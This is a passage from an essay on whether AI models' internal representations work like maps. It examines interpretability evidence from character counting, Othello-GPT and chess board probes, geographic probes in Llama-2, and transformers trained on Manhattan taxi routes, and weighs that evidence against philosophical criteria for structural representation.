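The model can also lose track of its position in the line. In files that record changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a new point from which to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the next line break. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. Those with the largest effects were mostly symbols from computer code, and the effect tended to be larger when a string drew more attention away from the previous line break.

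The mechanism wouldn't reduce to a set of separate detectors even if it were described as a table, as a sceptic could do. One entry would pair the feature for "35 to 50 characters so far" with the feature for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters". Gurnee and colleagues accept that such a description can be accurate, but prefer the curve because it is simpler. Every entry in the table would still relate two codes by the same rule, that the line width should be slightly larger than the character count. The mechanism also handles counts that fall between the ten features, which a list of memorised pairs wouldn't do.

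It is less clear how widely the result applies. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study using open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a result contrary to Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

### Could the shapes be by-products?

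A network could acquire a circle of months without ever needing one. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces the circle to which words people write near each other. Once we allow for how common each month's name is, the rate at which two months appear together depends only on the time between them. If we put these rates in a table, each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. The main components of any such table are regular waves. An embedding that reproduces the table therefore gives a month at angle x on the calendar the coordinates

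(a₁ cos x, a₁ sin x, a₂ cos 2x, a₂ sin 2x, …).

The first pair makes a circle, and the later, weaker pairs add ripples.

Simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia also have this circle. It remains even when researchers delete the co-occurrences between months, because words like "ski" and "beach" still link each month to a season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

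This helps to explain how GPT-2 can have a circle of months and still fail at the arithmetic. A network could still learn to use such a circle, even if it acquired the shape for other reasons, just as a traveller could use Ramsey's driftwood as a map. But the theory makes it harder to say what the circle's target is, since the circle matches both the calendar and the statistics of words. The two are connected, because the time of year influences what people write about.

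The curve for character counts needs a different explanation, because the text doesn't state the counts. Gurnee and colleagues explain its shape as a form of compression. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would take up too much room, but a straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise. They produced similar ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from the interventions and the attention heads' weights, not from the ripples, since the simulation produced those without counting anything.

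### How close do they come to maps?

Character counting comes closest to meeting Gładziejewski's four conditions. It meets those of structural similarity and use better than the other cases do, because researchers have found the comparison in the model's weights. The helix is a strong second, but the account of how the model uses it is less complete. The circle of months has the right shape, but the best evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is that the model adds months by other means.

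Decoupling is only partial. The count follows the text as closely as a thermostat's strip follows the temperature, but the decision to break the line depends on a word that hasn't been written yet. Late in the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is likely to write next. It encodes these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the encoding of the number of characters remaining, the prediction of a line break changed too. The model in effect checks whether "aluminum" fits on the line before writing it, much as the traveller tries a road on her map, although the model checks only one word, one step ahead.

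There is no evidence that the model detects errors in its count. Text whose line width changes partway through would be a good test, since each new line would then conflict with the model's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how the model adapts to such text.

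## Does a game-playing model's board state mirror the board?

To predict moves in a board game, a model has to track a whole arrangement, in which it matters which squares are adjacent, rather than the single number it needs to count characters. This makes a game-playing model a good place to look for something like the traveller's map.

Researchers have mostly studied this question using Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to know who holds it now.

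### A model that reads only move lists

The idea of testing whether a language model tracks the board came from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). The paper proposed chess because researchers know the exact position after every move and can query a model about it with simple prompts.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) went on to examine a model's internals. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C4 and H6. The input included neither the rules nor the board. The vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square that players can move to, and nothing marked C4 as a neighbour of B4.

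The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which test for a direction, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes made of small two-layer networks were wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained model.

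To find out whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the model finish its prediction. If the edited board allowed five legal moves, for example, they compared these with the model's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Scored against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edit worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, so the later layers follow the board code even when it contradicts the list of moves.

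### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Othello-GPT instead encodes discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

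A little algebra explains the gap. Let *s* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *s* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. If the model encodes *s* and *t* along two directions, a linear probe can only compute something of the form

*as* + *bt* + *c*.

A black disc has (*s*, *t*) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the probe's outputs for these two cases add up to 2*c*. A white disc has (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those outputs also add up to 2*c*. Since 2*c* can't be both positive and negative, no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* makes the output positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

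Nanda and colleagues could now edit the model's board state by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors per position for their edits and the earlier ones.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
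| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: edits in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

They also found that the model doesn't rely only on the board code to make predictions. From about move 30, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first decode the whole board correctly. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. But the model still uses the board code late in the game, as the last row shows.

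Chess has more kinds of piece and many more possible positions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on real games, one character at a time. Linear probes again recovered the board, and Karvonen could edit the model's internal board state. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. Adding a "skill" direction to its activations increased its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

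### Two ways to store a board

Beckmann and Queloz take the Othello results to show that the network has an internal model of an external state. They compare the network to an unseen caller who keeps naming legal moves in your Othello game and turns out to have laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. The comparison assumes that the network's board state is arranged like the board, which the probes and edits don't show. Those tests would have given the same results if the caller had kept the seeds in 64 labelled jars, in no particular order.

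If the model stores the board in jars, it has 64 detectors, each of which tracks who holds one square. Its later layers must then contain the information about which squares lie in a line. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are three squares in a row. I can move to *a* if *a* is empty, *b* is theirs and *c* is mine. A neuron can check this by computing

E*ₐ* + T*ᵦ* + M*𝒸* − 2,

where E*ₐ* is 1 if *a* is empty and 0 otherwise, T*ᵦ* is 1 if *b* is theirs, and M*𝒸* is 1 if *c* is mine. The result is positive only if all three conditions hold. The neuron needs a direction for each condition, but it makes no difference whether the directions for *a* and *b* are more alike than those for *a* and *c*. The layout of the board would show up only in which conditions each neuron combines, and Ramsey would call that a disposition of the network.

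If the model stores the board as a grid, its codes for the squares are arranged like the squares. For example, one fixed transformation might turn the code for any square into the code for the square to its right. The model could then apply the same rule everywhere: *empty here, theirs one step along, mine two steps along*. It would make mistakes if the arrangement of the codes stopped matching the arrangement of the squares, and a structural representation requires that the model depend on this match.

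### Rules about particular squares

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the neurons Lin's team found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the codes for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is reasonable because the player at A4 has probably trapped some of those discs. But the rule covers only this part of the board, and it will sometimes be wrong because it doesn't depend on who held B4 and C4 before the move.

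Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent holds D1. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons with the trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately.

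Singh and colleagues also removed the neurons that respond to one particular line of discs that makes a move legal. For moves outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions. In positions where a different line made the same move legal, this happened only 0.76% of the time. The damage was therefore specific but only partial in most positions, and the model probably has other ways to find the same move. They mention one mechanism that their trees miss, a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and aren't based on rules.

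These results favour the view that the model uses separate rules for different places on the board. If one general rule covered the whole board, it would be hard to damage the model's response to only one line. A useful further control would be to test a line of the same shape elsewhere on the board, which damage to a general rule should also affect. The network's design also makes separate rules likely. A feedforward layer applies each neuron once to the whole activation vector and can't move a neuron from square to square, so even weights set by hand would need a copy of the rule for each place.

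The board code is more important than the phrase "bag of heuristics" can make it sound. The rules for legal moves all use the same square codes, and editing one code changes every move that depends on that square. A smoke alarm differs because its one state has only one effect.

The rules that update Othello-GPT's board state resemble the links between a rat's place cells. Cells for nearby places activate each other, and a move at A4 changes the model's codes for the squares beside it. If links between cells can make a map in the rat, it would be unfair to dismiss the links between square codes just because they depend on weights. But the rat may also use its links to run through routes while it sits still, whereas Othello-GPT's links have only been shown to help it process the moves in its list.

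### Do neighbouring squares have similar codes?

To look for a grid in their probes, Li and colleagues plotted each square's probe weights as a point and joined the points for neighbouring squares. The result looked roughly like a board, but probes for an untrained network also produced a jumbled version of one.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) sought stronger evidence. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. In the examples they show, the square whose code was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. They conclude that the models learn the board's layout.

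The similarity scores don't support this very well. They compare models with each other, not with the board, so they could be high because the models had all learned, say, which squares players tend to use early in the game. Yuan and Søgaard also computed them for models trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on random games still made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time, so any similarity between them didn't come from a good grasp of Othello. The examples of neighbouring squares are more relevant, but there are few of them, and nobody tested whether the models used the similarity.

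Better evidence comes from Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Ordinary probes for Othello-GPT use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has to build all of these from 64 square codes and three state codes. Its score for square *s* being in state *c* is

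*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*𝒸,

where *r*ₛ is the code for the square, *f*𝒸 is the code for the state, and *B* is a table of numbers that the probe computes from the model's activations. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe was 99% accurate, although it had little more than half as many adjustable numbers as the ordinary probes.

Lee and colleagues then checked which squares had the most similar codes. About 60% of the squares with codes most similar to a given square's were next to it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their codes were. This fell to 24% when the probe read artificial activations, in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector. It fell to 3% when Lee and colleagues trained the probe on boards with randomly chosen colours.

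The codes seem to be arranged a little like a grid, but Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the model uses this arrangement. When they edited the board through their probe, the model's predictions changed to match almost perfectly. Ordinary linear edits worked about as well, though, and both kinds change only what is on a square, not how the codes are arranged. The grid could also be a by-product, like the circle of months. Neighbouring squares often fill up at similar times and belong to the same player, so training might give them similar codes even if no later layer compared them. The artificial activations show how much those patterns affect the probe, but not how they affected what the model learned.

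### Looking for squares with autoencoders

If the model has separate detectors for each square, one might expect a sparse autoencoder to find them. Board games are useful for checking this because researchers know in advance what the features should be. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) graded autoencoders on whether they recovered properties such as "there is a knight on F3".

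In an early attempt on Othello-GPT, Robert Huben and colleagues used autoencoders and found only 9 of 180 board features (2024 report, cited in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, *From States to Dynamics*, 2026).

This probably has more to do with autoencoders than with Othello-GPT. All 64 squares have a state at every move. Even if an autoencoder treated "empty" as the default, it would need dozens of active features late in the game, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It could lower the penalty by using one feature for several discs that often occur together. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model did need far more active features than language models do, and that their number grew as the board filled up. In some layers the count came close to 128, the number of entries in that model's activation vector.

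Cao and colleagues could still decode the board from an autoencoder's features together. Failing to find a "D4 is mine" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a detector for D4. Finding that feature also wouldn't show whether the code for D4 was usefully related to the code for D5.

### Boards that allow the same moves

We can also study what a model encodes by testing which positions it treats as the same. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, and *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) checked whether Othello models accept the same continuations after two such orders. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the model trained on championship games often didn't, although the one trained on random games did much better. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of the championship model's moves with other legal moves, most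 of its games became invalid. Li and colleagues had also found the championship model's board code less accurate, with a probe error of 9.4% at best.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what models learn easily. They chose openings that reach the same board after ten moves by different routes, and gave each distinct board along the way a random label of 0 or 1. They then trained a model further on 100 labelled examples, recorded its predictions for other positions, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for the same board, however it was reached, and should often give different answers for different boards.

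The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The second score was 0.63 for boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the other four kinds of network they tested. They conclude that the models group boards by which moves are legal next and don't rely on the full board.

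Their other results make this weaker evidence against the board code than it seems. They trained models to answer questions about the whole board, such as whether it holds more black or white discs. The transformer that had already learned Othello got 96% of these right, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The scores were 97% and 86% on whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half. So earlier training makes information about the board easier to use, including information that legal moves don't reveal.

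Both findings make sense if the full board is available in the middle layers and the last layers mostly prepare the list of legal moves. When further training uses only 100 examples of a random labelling, it may build on what the last layers already provide. Researchers could check this by training a new output directly on layer 5.

The result does matter for success relevance, the second of Williams's questions. A correspondence with the board helps to explain the model's success only where it affects which moves are legal. If two boards differ by a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal next, distinguishing them doesn't improve the model's current prediction, and the model can use the whole list of moves again for the one after.

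### A board that the model never sees

A smoke alarm has to be where the smoke is, while a map can be used far from the place it shows. Othello-GPT has no contact with a board, and when a program generates a new list of moves, there may be no physical board at all. The model's board state therefore seems to be usable in the absence of its target, as a map is, but whether the target is really absent depends on what we take it to be.

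*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the target as the dynamics of Othello, meaning the rules that turn one position into the next, and notes that we also need a convention linking each symbol to a square. We need the convention because rotating the board 180 degrees changes every legal game into another legal game, so the model's codes match the rotated board just as well. The pattern of play therefore doesn't determine whether a code stands for C4 or for F5, where C4 ends up after the rotation. That depends on how people named the squares in the training games.

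If the target is the current position, it isn't part of the input, but the list of moves determines it. The codes follow that list much as a thermostat's strip follows the temperature, although by a far longer calculation. Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits over several layers because the next layer partly restored the original disc, presumably using information from the unedited moves. That is at most weak decoupling. It also isn't error detection in Gładziejewski's sense, since no failed prediction prompted the correction.

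Cao and colleagues have come closer to finding signs of errors. They gave Othello-GPT games that contained an illegal move, and linear probes could identify whether the player had used an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or moved out of turn. They also scored moves using how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, and a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Illegal moves are detectable in the activations, but Cao and colleagues have yet to test whether this difference has any effect.

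Stronger decoupling would require the model to work out a position that the list of moves hasn't reached, as a player does when she imagines the board after a possible move. Predicting random legal moves doesn't require this. Yuan and Søgaard had their models produce two moves in a row, and even with all the random games as training data, error rates rose from under 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%. But a model can take its own first move as input for the second, so this task doesn't require imagining a future board either. A better test would be to look for the next position in the activations before the model has chosen a move, edit it, and see whether the choice changes.

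Othello-GPT found the right moves even on boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach, which is the best reason to say that its board code stands in for the board. It can't have learned a response to each of those positions as a whole, so it found the moves by combining the codes for individual squares. This is more than passing on a signal, but it would work equally well whether or not the codes were arranged like the squares on the board.

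### How to scramble a board

The evidence so far suggests that Othello-GPT uses a set of square codes in place of the position, and that most of its information about the layout is in the weights that connect them. An experiment that scrambled the layout could challenge this, but it is harder to design than the one with four cities on a road.

If we swapped the codes for two squares, such as C4 and G7, after the model had computed the board state, and did so without changing any weights, we would only exchange what is on those squares. Judging by the earlier edits, the model would then give the legal moves for the new board. To scramble the layout, we would have to change which direction stands for which square, and then correct the weights that every later neuron uses to read each square.

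For the feedforward layers, we can predict the outcome without running the experiment. If we rearrange the square codes by any reversible linear transformation, we can correct each neuron's weights so that its weighted sum is exactly the same as before. So the neuron will recover completely whether or not the old codes formed a grid. In this respect, these neurons are like the consumer that looked up mayors.

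A grid could still matter to attention, which uses one fixed operation to compare the codes at different points in the move list. An attention head might find earlier moves close to the latest one by matching similar codes, which would help the model decide which discs to flip. The heads that Nanda and colleagues describe select moves by player, and researchers could use the same method to look for heads that select by nearness. If such heads exist, researchers could change their match scores so that distant squares scored like neighbours, then check whether the model made more mistakes about flipped discs as the scores departed further from the real distances.

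In another experiment, researchers could train Othello-GPT further on a version of the game in which diagonal lines no longer count, but correct its predictions only for moves on the left half of the board. If the model has a separate rule for each line, it should keep predicting diagonal captures on the right half. If it applies one rule across a shared layout, it should stop predicting them there too. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on one or several Othello-like games and released its game engine, so the materials for this test already exist.

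## Do language models' encodings of places work as a map?

Othello-GPT tracks one small board, and every prediction it makes depends on the state of that board. A general language model's training text names many thousands of real places, but their locations only occasionally matter for predicting the text. Researchers can still draw a recognisable map of the world from the model's activations. We still need to know whether the model uses that map, and whether the map represents the earth or the way people write about it.

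### Reading coordinates off names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected six large sets of names, three of places and three of people, works or events with known dates. They ran each name through Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at its last word fragment. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations, and tested the probes on names left out of training. In the table, an R² of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

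| What the probe read | Number of names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
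| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probes with an extra layer did hardly any better, so a weighted sum is enough to extract the information. The probes also worked fairly well on kinds of places they weren't trained on, such as natural landmarks.

Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions. When they switched off one of these in Llama-2-7B, the model got worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". When they held another neuron at different values, the model changed the decade it gave for a famous song, film or book. These neurons affect the output, but a detector that responded to European places and made the word "Europe" more likely would also affect it.

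### The probe can supply the map

Gurnee and Tegmark point out a problem with their main result. Suppose a model encodes only which country a place is in, and gives each country a direction perpendicular to all the others. Places in Norway get the code (1, 0, 0), places in France (0, 1, 0) and places in Kenya (0, 0, 1). A probe with the weights 60, 46 and 0 will output 60 for Norway, 46 for France and 0 for Kenya, which are roughly the right latitudes. But the distance between any two of the codes is √2, so in activation space France is as far from Norway as it is from Kenya. The information about where the countries are is all in the probe's weights, which it learned from the coordinates that the researchers trained it on.

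To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. With Llama-2-70B the share was 16%, compared with 7% when the country was included in training and 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the rest of the world but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes relative positions. They accept that a hierarchy of regions, such as *in Scandinavia* and *in Europe*, could produce the same result.

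Later work strengthens the worry about countries. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that guessing the average coordinates for each place's country scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B correlated only weakly with the true coordinates, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes did worse than guessing the average location of the missing places.

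Llama-2-7B's activations probably encode some local layout as well as country labels. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a place's country could predict and trained new probes on the rest. These probes could no longer locate places on a world map, but their predictions within countries correlated with the true coordinates at 0.55 and 0.53.

The formula used to score a probe can also shape the map. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained one kind of probe to minimise errors in degrees and another to minimise distances over the earth's surface. Both kinds used the same activations from GPT-Neo, a small language model. The first produced shapeless blobs in which China and Japan overlapped, while the second produced separate countries, with a hint of the Chinese and American borders. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-Neo encodes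 the geometry of the earth, but the second probe got the shape of the earth from its scoring formula.

### Word statistics that resemble geography

Even if the layout does belong to the model, it could represent word statistics rather than the earth. Williams raised this rival explanation for capital cities, and it applies here too, because people tend to mention nearby places together. The match with the real places would then be a side effect.

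*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traced the circle of months to word statistics. It also applies the same theory to the 48 contiguous US states, using distance on the map instead of time between months. The theory predicts that an embedding's main components will vary gradually across the country, and the components of real word embeddings and language models look similar. A weighted sum of a few such components can approximate latitude or longitude, so a probe could recover a map from a system that had learned only which names occur together.

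Barenholtz tested how well word statistics alone predict location by using static word vectors, with no network to process the names. Predicting coordinates from the average vector of the words in each place's name gave scores between 0.50 and 0.59. Some of the associations behind these scores are quite indirect. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of western places were closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue".

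Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places that share a name, scored 0.79, about the same as the language model Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 on the same places, and its typical error was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models have no internal map. The extra precision could come from such a map or from a richer record of how people use words, and we can't tell which by decoding.

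Colour words raise the same problem. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the similarities among models' codes for 18 common English colour words with the similarities people see among the colours. In the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, with the words placed in sentences, the rank correlation was between 0.23 and 0.26. It reached 0.23 for static word vectors and 0.17 for simple counts of which words occur within three words of each other. The language models' advantage was a little clearer with linear probes. After subtracting what a probe could explain when the colours were shuffled, the scores were up to 0.78 for language models and 0.72 for static vectors.

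The structural condition that Goldstein and Levinstein apply to colour words treats a match as enough for representation. By that condition, a table of word counts would represent colours too. Abdou and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results can't show that the models use the match.

### Moving cities inside a model

Chen and colleagues did intervene. They gave GPT-Neo the name of a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and checked whether the model's next word was the right country. They changed the activation at the end of the city's name, midway through the network, in 80 small steps. Each step moved the probe's output closer to the city's true coordinates in one version and further from them in the other.

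Moving towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, or fewer than two extra correct answers in a thousand. Moving away from them reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could add little.

The method itself may explain much of this asymmetry. Suppose the probe is linear and each step changes its error by 5%. Eighty steps in the right direction would reduce an error of 1,000 kilometres to about 17 kilometres, while 80 steps in the wrong direction would increase it to almost 50,000 kilometres, more than the earth's circumference. (Chen and colleagues also used more complex probes, so these figures are only an illustration.) A push that large might ruin an activation whether or not the model used it to locate anything. Chen and colleagues needed to compare it with an equally large push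 in a random direction, but they don't report that comparison for this task.

They did try random changes in another experiment, where they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Random changes did not affect its accuracy. When they pushed the code for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change its answer. This is better evidence than the collapse in accuracy, because the scores changed in the direction one would expect. But the classifier was a consumer that the researchers had added, and its scores may have shifted because the push made Tokyo's code look more South American in general.

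Naming a city's country also doesn't require a map, because a model could store one response for each region of activation space, much as the consumer in the four-cities example looked up mayors. To test for a map, we need questions whose answers depend on two places at once.

Williams also criticizes Chen and colleagues for changing only the match with geography. He proposes an experiment that would also change the match with word statistics and compare the effects. Barenholtz's work could be adapted for this. When he removed the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that static word vectors could predict, the probes' scores for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. He didn't test how the removal affected the model's own answers. Researchers could measure that, then remove an equally large part that fits the coordinates but not the word vectors, and see which removal harms the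 answers more.

### What counts as success for a model trained on text?

To say which removal does more damage, we need to know what the model is supposed to get right. This is hard to determine for a system that has only dealt with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can take one person's place. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it has no idea what a coconut is.

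On a structural theory, the octopus could represent coconuts without having touched one, but only if a match between its internal structure and real coconuts helps explain its success. Williams argues that training history determines what counts as success, much as a frog's history makes catching a fly, not a pellet, a success. A language model succeeds when it produces the kind of output that led training to keep its current dispositions.

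Training a model to predict text rewards it for predicting the word that comes next, whether or not the text is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that has only learned to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw". Many chatbots go through a second stage of training in which people rate their answers, partly for honesty. Williams thinks this training preserves a model's tendency to give an answer partly because the answer is true, so "Warsaw" would be a failure for these models.

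He allows that a pure predictor might represent more than words. It might use the real relations between countries and capitals as an intermediate step, for example to work out what someone with a poor grasp of geography would write. But he thinks Chen and colleagues used the wrong standard by scoring GPT-Neo, a pure predictor, against the true countries. He may be right, though the choice of standard probably made little difference to their results, because a city's real country is usually also the most likely next word.

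The contrast between training on prediction and training on human ratings is less sharp than Williams suggests. Williams argues that prediction isn't aimed at truth because, once the text is fixed, the facts have no further effect on training. But the same is true once a person has rated an answer. If the raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". And people write "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is" because Warsaw is the capital, so facts do influence prediction training indirectly.

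Careful raters tie a model's success to the facts more closely than ordinary text does, but only by degree. A model rewarded in training for giving directions that worked on real streets would be a clearer case. Gurnee and Tegmark also found their encodings in versions of Llama-2 that had only learned to predict text, so anyone arguing that human feedback gives such an encoding a real-world target would have to show that the feedback kept or changed the encoding because it led to true answers.

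### Comparing two places

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) comes closer to asking a model to use a map. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions that compared two people's birth or death years, or the latitudes of two places. They found low-dimensional parts of activation space that encoded these numbers, and changing the activations there changed the answers. The model they examined most closely got around 75% of the year questions right, but only 56% of the latitude questions, where guessing would get about half. They had already removed places whose latitude the model couldn't state. So the model could often give the latitudes of two places and still fail to say which was further north, which we would not expect if it were using a map.

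More recent interventions have mostly dealt with small scenes instead of geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) isolated three dimensions that encoded where objects were in a described scene. Adding a direction such as *right* changed where the model said an object was. However, the direction was added at the last position in the prompt, where the model is about to choose its answer, so it may have made the word "right" more likely without changing where the model represented the object.

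*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a test in which a model followed a series of movement instructions. Copying in activations from a different spatial situation shifted the model's answers towards the path that fitted that situation. This worked best in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers, so the effect wasn't just on the choice of words. Removing the most important spatial features also reduced accuracy on orientation questions by 29%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. These results show that the model uses an encoded position or heading, but not that it compares one position with another.

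The best candidate for a model that compares locations comes from models that take images as well as text. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found location codes attached to the words for objects in a picture. In one example, giving a bottle the code for the left and a plant the code for the right changed the model's answer about how the two were arranged. Across 11 models, edits of this kind reversed a median of 64.6% of answers. If the model compares the two codes, changing only the plant's code to move it past the bottle should also reverse the answer, but if the model just reads *left* from the bottle's code, that edit should have no effect.

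None of these experiments shows a language model working out the distance or direction between two real places from its encodings of them. Researchers could test for this by asking a model whether Madrid or Warsaw is closer to Paris. Madrid is closer by a little over 300 kilometres, so if the model is comparing distances, its answer should change when researchers have moved the encoding of Madrid, in small steps, about that much farther from Paris. Returning Madrid to its original position and moving the encoding of Paris far enough towards Warsaw should also change the answer.

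### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Some of the most detailed evidence about maps comes from models trained on routes rather than text. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan's network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks.

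All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and probes could usually recover the taxi's location. As in their Othello test, the researchers checked whether each model accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same place ("consistency" in the table). They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

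| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Consistency (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

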